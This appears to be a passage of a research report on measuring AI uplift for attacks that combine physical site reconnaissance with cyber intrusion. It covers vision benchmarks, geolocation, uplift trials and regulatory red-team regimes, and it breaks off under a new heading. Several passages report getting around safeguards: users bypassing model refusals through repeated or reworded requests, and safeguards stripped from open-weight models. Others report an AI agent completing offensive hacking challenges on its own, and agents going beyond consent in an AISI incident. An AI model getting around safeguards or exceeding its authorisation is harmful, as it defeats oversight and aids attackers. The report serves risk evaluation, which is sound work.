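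The best models were fairly good at recognising events. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82 out of 100 at judging whether a described event had happened, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 78% of questions about the videos correctly. Weaker models tended to miss real events more often than they accepted false descriptions. One version of Qwen3-VL rejected 75% of false descriptions but recognised only 51% of real events.

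All the models were worse at timing. When a model had to give the start and end of an event, the best score was 55.7, where 100 means the predicted and actual periods match exactly. Models often described an event correctly but put it at the wrong time. This would limit their use for learning a site's routines, where the time of a delivery or shift change matters as much as the fact that it happened.

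Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 76 at following a single object through a video, while specialised tracking programs scored about 80. The tracking videos were all computer-generated warehouse scenes, so results on real footage could differ. The real footage elsewhere in the benchmark came mainly from two American cities. The researchers have not yet tested people on the same tasks, and their sample includes no low-angle industrial cameras.

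An average score can also hide near-total failure on one type of video. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scored 41 for describing and timing all the events in warehouse videos but only 8 for road videos. NVIDIA helped develop the benchmark, so it published this unflattering result about its own model.

*VANTAGE-Bench*, an announcement by Clemson University, the other institution involved, reports that a representative open-weight model scored roughly 24 points lower at pointing to objects than on a similar consumer benchmark. The paper, by contrast, finds almost no difference for two sizes of Qwen3-VL and an eight-point advantage for the largest. The paper's figures are the better guide because it gives full results for each model.

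### Heat, depth and X-rays

Some sensors record things the human eye can't see. A thermal camera measures emitted heat, and a depth sensor measures how far away each point is. Developers usually convert the readings into an ordinary-looking picture before giving them to a model. The model may then mistake a hot area in a thermal image for a brightly lit one.

Chung, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models for this kind of mistake in *Are Vision-Language Models Truly Understanding Multi-vision Sensor?*, with uses such as self-driving cars, security systems and medical diagnosis in mind. The test included questions about what was in the picture and questions about what the readings meant physically. The table gives the accuracy of the three commercial models on the questions about physical meaning.

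| Model | Thermal | Depth | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 33.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 68.7% | 32.5% | 76.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.4% | 44.5% | 72.9% |

The models did worst on depth. GPT-4o identified the objects in 85% of depth images, so it recognised the contents much better than it understood the measurements. After the researchers used their own method to train a small open-weight model on about 600 sensor images, its accuracy on the physical depth questions rose from 19% to 60%. This suggests that the models lacked relevant examples rather than the capacity to learn.

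Newer models have overcome some of these problems. In *ThermEval*, Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models with about 55,000 questions on thermal images, such as how many people were present or which of two people had the warmer forehead. They conclude that models consistently fail to reason about temperature. Some models ignored the image and answered with normal body temperature.

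The paper's results for Gemini 3 Pro are considerably better than that conclusion implies. The model's estimates of the temperature at a marked point were off by an average of 1.9°C, compared with 2.7°C for humans. It was also slightly better than humans at ranking the warmth of one person's body parts, but worse at comparing two people, with 74% correct against 84% (guessing would give 50%).

Giving a model images from two kinds of sensor can make it less accurate than giving it images from one. *Thermo-VL* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL answered 83% of questions correctly with visible-light images and 86% with thermal images, but only 76% with both. A model designed to use both scored 89%, though its makers also built the test.

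None of these tests covers industrial equipment. ThermEval's temperature questions are about the bodies of 35 volunteers. Shrivastava and colleagues mention finding industrial faults as a use for thermal cameras, but a model that can compare the temperatures of two foreheads may be unable to judge whether an electrical transformer's temperature is normal.

### Developers' own tests

When OpenAI released its first widely available model that accepted images, its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) treated geolocation as a privacy risk because it could reveal the location of people who did not want others to know it. OpenAI was somewhat reassured that the model could usually get no closer than the right city. Three years later, Anthropic's best model placed almost a quarter of its test photographs within 1 km of their true location.

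Developers' formal ratings of dangerous capabilities focus on subjects other than physical reconnaissance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the ability to improve AI itself. It has no category for learning about a guarded site from images. A model's skill at this could still affect its cybersecurity rating, but only if a cyber test included pictures.

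Some biology tests use images. In 2025, Anthropic listed a "multimodal virology" test among its biological evaluations. The cyber tests it listed that year for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered areas including web applications, cryptography and networks, but none had a name that suggested images.

Anthropic's later work has moved towards physical tasks. *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, in which models fly a drone to locate and follow a target, a simple task of the kind used in aerial surveillance. Most image tests supply the pictures, but here the model has to control the drone that collects them. Real misuse has also influenced what Anthropic tests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance among seven areas in which the company disrupted harmful activity between December 2025 and August 2026.

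### How developers train models to refuse

OpenAI added safety examples to GPT-4V's training data and further protections to the surrounding system. It described the model's refusals to answer questions about people as "fairly broad but imperfect". A refusal rule for geolocation is hard to get right because the same request may come from a stalker, a journalist or someone sorting old holiday photos.

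Developers measure two kinds of error. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports how often the models avoid answers that break the company's rules and how often they comply with harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with "safe completions", a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe, so the model can help with part of a request. It had previously trained models mainly to refuse or comply. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that the new method made the model both safer and more helpful, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Those results are for disallowed content in general and don't establish how well the method works for photographs of places.

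Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, argue against refusing all geolocation requests. They tested whether 14 models could judge from a picture how much detail about its location was appropriate to disclose. The models often revealed too much in sensitive situations, and users could get around the models' limits on disclosure by rewording requests.

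Safeguards on commercial models also don't apply to open-weight ones. Kimi K3 had a much larger median error than Anthropic's best model, but it still placed one photograph in six within 1 km, and anyone who downloads it can run it without a company monitoring for misuse.

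## Trials that compare people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. Researchers have done this for hacking and biology. The biology trials are the best precedent for physical reconnaissance because some tested practical laboratory work as well as written answers.

### How a randomised trial works

Researchers start by recruiting people with skills similar to those of the attackers they are worried about, since real attackers don't volunteer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that accepted only people with two weeks or less of practical experience in the main techniques.

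The researchers then group the recruits by skill, since AI may help a beginner and an engineer by different amounts. Within each group, they randomly select who gets AI. If recruits chose for themselves, the most capable might all choose AI, and the researchers could mistake their ability for the effect of the AI.

All participants attempt the same task with the same time limit. The comparison group keeps its ordinary tools, including the internet. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so keeping AI away from this group takes effort. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported using AI occasionally.

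The researchers then compare the share of each group that completed the task. They count people who give up as failures, because leaving them out could make a group look better than it was. In the laboratory trial, the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. But the participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

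The choice of comparison group determines what a trial can show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. One group used Reflection's new model, Beam, and the other used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The Beam group scored lower. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to the danger from models already available, but both models might still give a novice far more help than the internet alone.

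*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the result came from the person and the model together or the person passed on the model's answer.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and identified nine common problems. They judged that only one, that the AI can change during a trial, had little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial. In a post published by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's researchers counted four frontier models released during its eight weeks. Researchers can freeze the version that participants use, but then the result applies to a model that attackers may already have replaced.

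### RAND's hacking trial

RAND ran its trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each covering a complete attack. The challenges involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so any difference there would have been hard to detect. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

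AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them with every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were also not significant, and they compare only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, the finishers with and without AI were not equally skilled.

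Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request because of its safeguards, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial products with safeguards in place. An attacker using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed might have gained more.

RAND suggests that the larger gains for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts. Results from hacking contests suggest the opposite. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, experienced teams gained a lot from agents while less skilled teams did worse. A later report on contest results, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), adds that teams with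 AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges. These contests did not assign agents to teams at random, so the differences may partly reflect which teams chose to use them.

### How many people a trial needs

RAND's trial may have been too small to settle the matter. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the true completion rates without and with AI. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

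*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a chain without AI, a figure chosen for illustration, and that 38% complete it with AI, an 18-point rise like the one RAND observed. Then *n* = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.236) / 0.0324, or about 96 people per group.

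| Assumed rise in completion | Power | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 38% | 80% | 96 |
| 20% to 38% | 95% | 159 |
| 20% to 25% | 80% | 1,091 |

If 157 people split evenly by AI access and then by two levels of skill, each of the four groups has about 39 people. A trial of that size has about a 43% chance of detecting the 18-point rise among novices, if it is real. It would also be unlikely to show that novices gain more than technical people, because the observed gap between the two gains was 13 points and its standard error, under the same assumptions, is about 14 points.

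Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials need 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would take 318 novices in this example. They also recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Many trials are probably too small to meet these standards. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

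### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND later tried the challenges with a newer kind of product, an AI agent that can write and run commands itself. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the people in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

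RAND's finding of little uplift was already out of date when RAND published it on 28 May 2026. The last participants in that study had finished in January, and the re-test, published on 25 June, describes what AI could do by April. By December, OpenAI's newest models had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

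The re-test also changes what "with AI" means. A person using an agent can mostly state the goal and wait, whereas a chatbot user has to ask useful questions, understand the answers and carry them out. With an agent, skill at hacking may matter much less than being able to install the software, at least on challenges like these. But RAND changed the models and the way of using them at the same time, so the two studies don't show how much each change contributed. Testing the newer models as ordinary chatbots would help to separate the two effects.

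Sperisen and colleagues recruited no new participants, so their result corresponds to the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, not to a second uplift trial. Comparing it with the earlier human results suggests very large uplift on the harder chains, which almost nobody had completed. Real novices might do somewhat worse than RAND's researchers, for example by giving up when a process got stuck.

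The timings also have a flaw, because at least one run did not start from scratch. One model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND presents this as a warning that attackers could build on each other's work. This flaw hardly affects the main conclusion, because the agent beat the eight-hour limit by a wide margin. The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation, and RAND wants future tests to include them.

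### From written answers to laboratory work

Hacking challenges take place entirely on a computer. Biology offers better evidence on whether help with text and analysis carries over to physical work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers computer-based biology work. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

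The blog post *Novice Uplift?* discusses the main result, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the AI.

The headline figure may be an odds ratio. At the blog post's accuracy rates of 5% and 17%, the odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of 3.9, and rounding could explain the remaining difference from the headline figure.

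AISI found a similar gain in written protocols. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. This appears to be the 4.7-fold rise in odds that CSIS cites. If so, the probability rose by less than a factor of 4.7.

Hong and colleagues then tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. Their 153 participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the results don't depend on safeguards in the way that RAND's do.

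The main measure was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, for which about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Because so few people succeeded, the data were compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

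Other measures suggest that AI helped people get further through the tasks but did not help many more of them finish. The group with AI did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. In growing living cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fourfold gain like the one on computer-based tasks is therefore unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025.

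### Bad advice or unpractised hands

One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a job. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that focuses on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. The choice required only analysis, so a model could have made it for them.

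| People in the AI group | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |

The original count of people who chose correctly included those who had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones. Only 21% of that group succeeded, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle. When the recount left out people who had also requested wrong pieces, the success rate was 41%. That figure may overstate how well the others would have done with the right pieces, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. It is still good evidence that some of the difficulty that seemed to come from the manual work came from the analysis needed to choose the right pieces.

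Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. In a SecureBio post, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) call inexperience in the laboratory a weak safeguard. According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That doesn't establish uplift by itself, because some of Hong's participants succeeded without AI.

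Only a new trial with people can show how much an improvement in advice helps them. The researcher writing for METR proposes running one about every six months, and says the first trial cost $1.9 million. The researcher considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. This makes attacks like Stuxnet, which specialists built, harder to study.

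Even a large result would have to be converted into an estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a twofold rise in the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an outbreak.

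### How far the lesson applies to physical reconnaissance

No participant in these trials had to learn about a guarded site, so the biology results can only suggest what such a trial would find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Physical reconnaissance also includes both analysis, such as Langner's interpretation of control room photographs, and work that someone must do in person, such as getting close to equipment or noticing how staff behave.

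If the pattern carries over, AI would help most with analysis. A trial that gave people documents and pictures would then show more uplift than one that also required them to collect the information. An evaluator who ran only the first kind could overestimate the uplift for reconnaissance as a whole.

The comparison with a laboratory has limits. Hong's participants could try each task as often as they liked and check with instruments whether it had worked. Someone who misidentifies a machine in a photograph may not find out until much later, so a model's confident mistakes could set them back further. But interpreting a photograph takes no manual skill, so if bad advice was a large part of the problem in the laboratory, better models might improve this kind of work faster than they improve laboratory technique.

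A small pilot at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, is relevant because it tested AI advice about real equipment. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, first tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none, which shows that a model can be accurate about a subject in general and still be wrong about the machine in front of the user. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, a reasoning model that volunteers used through text. In the pilot itself, three of five people with o1 completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of five without it, but ten people are far too few to measure uplift.

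Uploading images did not clearly help in the larger trial either. About 60% of the people with AI uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into stages so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before, much as evaluators can start an agent's run at a later step. To measure how AI help with reconnaissance and AI help with intrusion combine, evaluators would need a two-factor trial that randomly assigns each kind of help separately.

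Automation could also reduce the physical work people have to do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments from plain-language requests and run them on the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of the equipment failures, and its makers did not measure how much it would help a novice. An outsider at a guarded plant has no such prepared workspace, so on-site reconnaissance will probably be harder to automate than routine laboratory work, except where an attacker can already see the site through someone else's cameras, as the GRU did.

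## How physical and cyber red teams test real sites

Trials with volunteers leave out guards, locked doors and security staff who might notice an attack. Red teams face all of these because they attack real organisations with permission. Financial regulators, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the US nuclear regulator all run or oversee these tests. Their aim is to find out how well defences work rather than how much AI helps an attacker, but these agencies have had to decide who may authorise a test, who may know about it and how to score it.

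### Threat-led tests in finance

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. In a threat-led test, researchers first work out who might attack an organisation and what those attackers could learn about it. Testers then imitate the attackers on live systems.

The UK's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, and its rules are in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the latest version of a similar framework that national authorities can choose to adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required many large financial firms to undergo such tests, at least every three years according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements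 and closely follows TIBER-EU. Where the two differ, the ECB (2025) tells the banks it supervises to follow DORA.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a test | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's agreement | The authority, or the firm as a volunteer | The authority, using set criteria |
| Who knows at the firm | A small control group | A small control team | A small control team and the management body |
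| Physical entry | May be out of scope | Allowed with safeguards, such as the firm's formal consent | Testers must have the skills for it |
| Length of testing | About 14 weeks, including planning | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |

The staff who defend the firm's networks, known as the blue team, don't know about the test because, according to the Commission, knowing would make them more alert than usual and change the result. Under CBEST, testing companies must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has warned its security staff or kept a vulnerable system out of the test.

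DORA comes closest to requiring physical reconnaissance. The researchers' report on the firm must contain "physical targeting information" where relevant, including ways into its premises. The researchers always come from outside the firm. They work separately from the testers and finish their report before the intrusion starts. An evaluator could therefore judge the reconnaissance apart from the intrusion, which is difficult when one team does both.

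### Flags, leg-ups and what the firm hands over

Before a test, the firm sets flags, which are objectives for the testers to reach in its important systems. The testers later report which flags they reached and missed and which routes worked, but the firm does not pass or fail. The blue team writes its own report on what it detected, and the two sides then review the attack together.

Testers who get stuck may receive a leg-up, such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the next stage. The control team has to record each leg-up. If one team reaches a flag without help and another reaches it after the firm let it into the network, their flag counts are equal, but only the first team has demonstrated a complete attack. Evaluators who start an AI agent's run at a later step need to record just as clearly what they supplied.

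Leg-ups help testers make better use of a short test, but other help from the firm makes the test less informative about reconnaissance. Real attackers may spend months preparing, so firms give the researchers some of the information a patient attacker could have found. Under CBEST, this includes the locations of sites and an overview of the systems in scope. If an AI model cut months of preparation to days, the test result might not change.

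The tests also stop short of serious damage. DORA forbids testers from intentionally interrupting a firm's critical functions. CBEST may allow them to go only as far as a position from which they could launch a destructive attack. Reaching that position is enough to show that a bank's defences failed. At an industrial plant, a test that ended there would not cover the understanding of the industrial process that Stuxnet's makers needed after they had gained access.

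Testers may not recruit a real insider by bribery or threats. Under CBEST, firms are asked to consider scenarios with a malicious employee, which partly makes up for this restriction. Testers can imitate the employee using a realistic staff account. Such a test measures the damage an insider could do, but not how hard it would be for attackers to find one.

### CISA's published assessments

CISA tests government bodies and companies that run critical infrastructure, and has published detailed, anonymised accounts of some tests. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes a 2022 test requested by a large infrastructure organisation with several sites. The team studied the organisation and its employees through public sources, got in by phishing and moved between sites over the network. The organisation never detected the team, even when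 the team tried to provoke a response. An additional login check kept the team out of one sensitive system.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) describes another test, in which the team got in through a backdoor that earlier security testers had left behind. DORA requires testers to remove backdoors when they finish. An AI agent in a live test would need to follow the same rule, and someone would have to check that it had.

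These accounts are much more informative to an evaluator than a list of flags, because they describe the sequence of an attack and the points where defenders could have noticed it. They are good evidence about how intrusions succeed against working organisations, but in both cases the team got in over a network, so they contain almost nothing about physical scouting.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

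The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at nuclear power plants with force-on-force exercises. A trained team plays the attackers and tries to reach equipment that the plant needs to stay safe, while the guards try to stop them. Both sides use simulated weapons. For safety, the plant knows about the exercise in advance and keeps other guards on duty to protect the site.

The attackers' abilities depend on the design basis threat, which the NRC defines as a general description of the adversaries that a plant must be able to defend against "with high assurance". It has been part of the agency's rules since 1979. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations, requires operators to use it to design their protection against sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The public version leaves out the sensitive details.

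A fixed description of the attacker would help AI evaluators too. CSIS wants every evaluation to specify the actor and what it starts with, and the nuclear industry has used such descriptions for decades. But the description can become outdated. If AI gives a small group skills that the NRC expects only from a larger one, a plant could meet the standard and still be unprepared.

The NRC added cyberattacks to the design basis threat in stages. A 2002 order dealt with threats from computer networks, and a 2003 order required operators to address further features of cyberattacks, according to the NRC's guide for newer plants. The agency left these requirements out of its public regulations because the information was sensitive (NRC, *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*). When the commissioners voted on a revised rule, Chairman Klein supported making cyberattack "an explicit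 element" of the threat (*Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*). The NRC published the final rule in 2007. Plants now have to protect their digital systems against cyberattacks "up to and including the design basis threat" (NRC, *Cyber Security Event Notifications*, 2015).

The regulations cover physical and cyber attack together, but the NRC inspects a plant's cybersecurity separately from its force-on-force exercises. A plant could do well in both and still be vulnerable to attackers who use a cyber intrusion to weaken its alarms. Snell and Rivers pointed out a similar gap in 2015.

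### The standard measure of physical protection

Security engineers summarise how well a site would withstand a physical attack with a formula that Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories set out in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001):

*P*<sub>E</sub> = *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>N</sub>

*P*<sub>E</sub> is the effectiveness of the system. *P*<sub>I</sub> is the probability that guards interrupt the intruders, which means reaching them before they finish. *P*<sub>N</sub> is the probability that the guards then neutralise them by capturing them, driving them off or otherwise stopping them.

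Interruption depends on timing as well as detection. If guards need five minutes to respond, an alarm that goes off when the intruders have eight minutes of work left is early enough, but one that goes off with four minutes left adds nothing to the probability of interruption (*P*<sub>I</sub>), however reliable it is.

If guards interrupt 90% of attacks and win 80% of the resulting confrontations, *P*<sub>E</sub> is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the attackers succeed 28% of the time. This calculation assumes the equipment works. At a modern site, the alarms, cameras and radios are computers or depend on them, so a cyber intrusion could change both probabilities. The figures below are invented.

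| Condition of the site | *P*<sub>I</sub> | *P*<sub>N</sub> | *P*<sub>E</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Alarms and cameras compromised | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Guards' communications compromised | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Both compromised | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

One way to include the cyber risk is to take an average. If attackers have a 20% chance of compromising the alarms and cameras, average effectiveness is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.62, a modest drop from 0.72. This average is right only if they attack whether or not the intrusion works. Attackers who can tell whether it has worked can wait until it does, and then face a system that stops them only 24% of the time.

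The effects of the two compromises also overlap. Separately they reduce effectiveness by 48 and 27 points, but together they reduce it by 57, less than the sum of 75. Attackers get through if the guards arrive too late or lose the confrontation, so either failure matters less when the other is already likely. An attacker who has help with one compromise therefore gains less from help with the other, as with the GRU's remote and close-access routes.

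The formula has a more basic limitation when attackers target a computer and their physical work is scouting. Guards cannot interrupt someone who is studying published photographs of a plant, so *P*<sub>E</sub> could stay at 0.72 while the attackers got the information they needed for an intrusion.

### One human step with a measured rate

Red-team reports seldom give the probability of a single human action, but Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) measured one in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. They left 297 USB drives around a University of Illinois campus. People picked up or moved 98% of the drives and opened files on at least 135 (45%). Most of those who answered a survey said they had wanted to find the owner.

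This base rate is a starting estimate of what happens without AI. It limits the possible uplift, because a step that already succeeds 45% of the time can improve by at most 55 percentage points, or a factor of about 2.2. AI could help more at steps that usually fail.

The rate may be very different at a guarded plant. The study took place on an open campus about a decade ago, and plant staff may be trained or have computers that reject unknown drives. The researchers could also detect an opened file only if the computer was online, so 45% is a minimum for the campus, and they could not measure how often a found drive would be plugged into an isolated computer. Even so, a real measurement with a known sample is more useful than an expert's guess, and most of the human steps in a blended attack have no comparable measurement.

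### Small samples and expert testers

Live tests are expensive and slow. A CBEST assessment usually takes 9 to 12 months, and the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* draws on only 13 assessments. It reports 469 successful tactics across them, or about 36 per assessment. These successes are not all independent, because one weak password policy can account for many of them at the same firm. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

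Suppose regulators had given AI to seven of 13 red teams and not to the other six. If all six teams without AI had failed, at least five of the seven with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

Nuclear exercises have the same problem. In 2023 the NRC carried out 184 security inspections, but Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) reports that only 18 were force-on-force inspections. The NRC counted 180 security inspections of all kinds in 2024 and 162 in 2025, when a lapse in government funding interrupted the programme. POWER, a trade magazine, reported that guards failed to protect the designated equipment in one of 23 exercises in 2014. That is a failure rate of 4%, but with so few exercises the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 22%.

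The testers are unusually skilled. Under DORA, an external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Between them, they must have worked on at least five earlier tests. These requirements are sensible because the teams attack banks' live systems, but they exclude the novices for whom AI may matter most. Comparing such teams with and without AI would therefore measure uplift only for experts.

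Most of the results are also confidential. CBEST firms remove technical details even from the reports they send to the regulator, which publishes only combined findings. For 2025 it groups the main weaknesses under five headings: infrastructure and data, access control, detection and response, network security, and staff awareness. Physical security is not among them, and an outsider can't tell whether the testers found few physical weaknesses, the testers hardly looked for any, or the regulator left them out. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* also gives combined results. Publishing more could help real attackers, so an AI evaluator would probably need confidential access to learn much from past exercises.

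### Permission and the Iowa arrests

Permission from one organisation may not be enough. In September 2019, police arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn inside the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired their employer, the security company Coalfire, to test its security, and the two men carried a letter of authorisation. But the county owned the building, and its sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise anyone to break into it. The court administration then said it had not expected the test to include forced entry.

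Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. The men later sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle.

The finance rules deal with both causes of the dispute. The control team and the authority agree on the scope in writing, and trusted people near the top of the firm's incident-reporting chain can stop staff from treating the test as a real attack. CBEST firms must confirm that contracts are in place before research begins, and testers need permission for every system in scope to avoid breaking the UK's Computer Misuse Act. Such arrangements work best when one firm controls the whole target. A blended test at a plant might also need consent from a landlord, an equipment supplier or the local police. If an AI agent took part, somebody would have to stop it from going beyond that consent, as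 the agents in AISI's July 2026 incident did.

### No published exercise with AI help for the physical part

Neither the 2025 CBEST findings nor CISA's accounts from 2023 and 2024 describe a red team that used AI for physical reconnaissance. The Bank of England mentions that highly capable attackers use AI-driven automation, but it doesn't report what AI added in any test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's work with Claude combined people and AI, but it used a simulated water plant, so there was no physical site to scout.

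Red teams may well have used AI in this way without saying so. Commercial testers can use the same models as everyone else, and their confidential reports might not record which tools they used to interpret a photograph or a floor plan. The lack of a published case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Still, there is no public measurement from these programmes of how much AI helps a red team with the physical half of an attack.

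## Whether current tests miss the combined uplift

No published exercise measures what AI adds to both halves of an attack. That gap matters only if such a measurement would reveal something that separate tests don't. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. Current tests of dangerous AI capabilities don't join physical reconnaissance to cyber intrusion.
2. Knowledge of the site is a bottleneck for attackers.
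3. AI models ease that bottleneck.
4. When a model helps with both halves, the joint gain is larger than separate tests imply.
5. Knowing the joint gain would change somebody's decision.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each is 80% likely, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

### What the tests leave out

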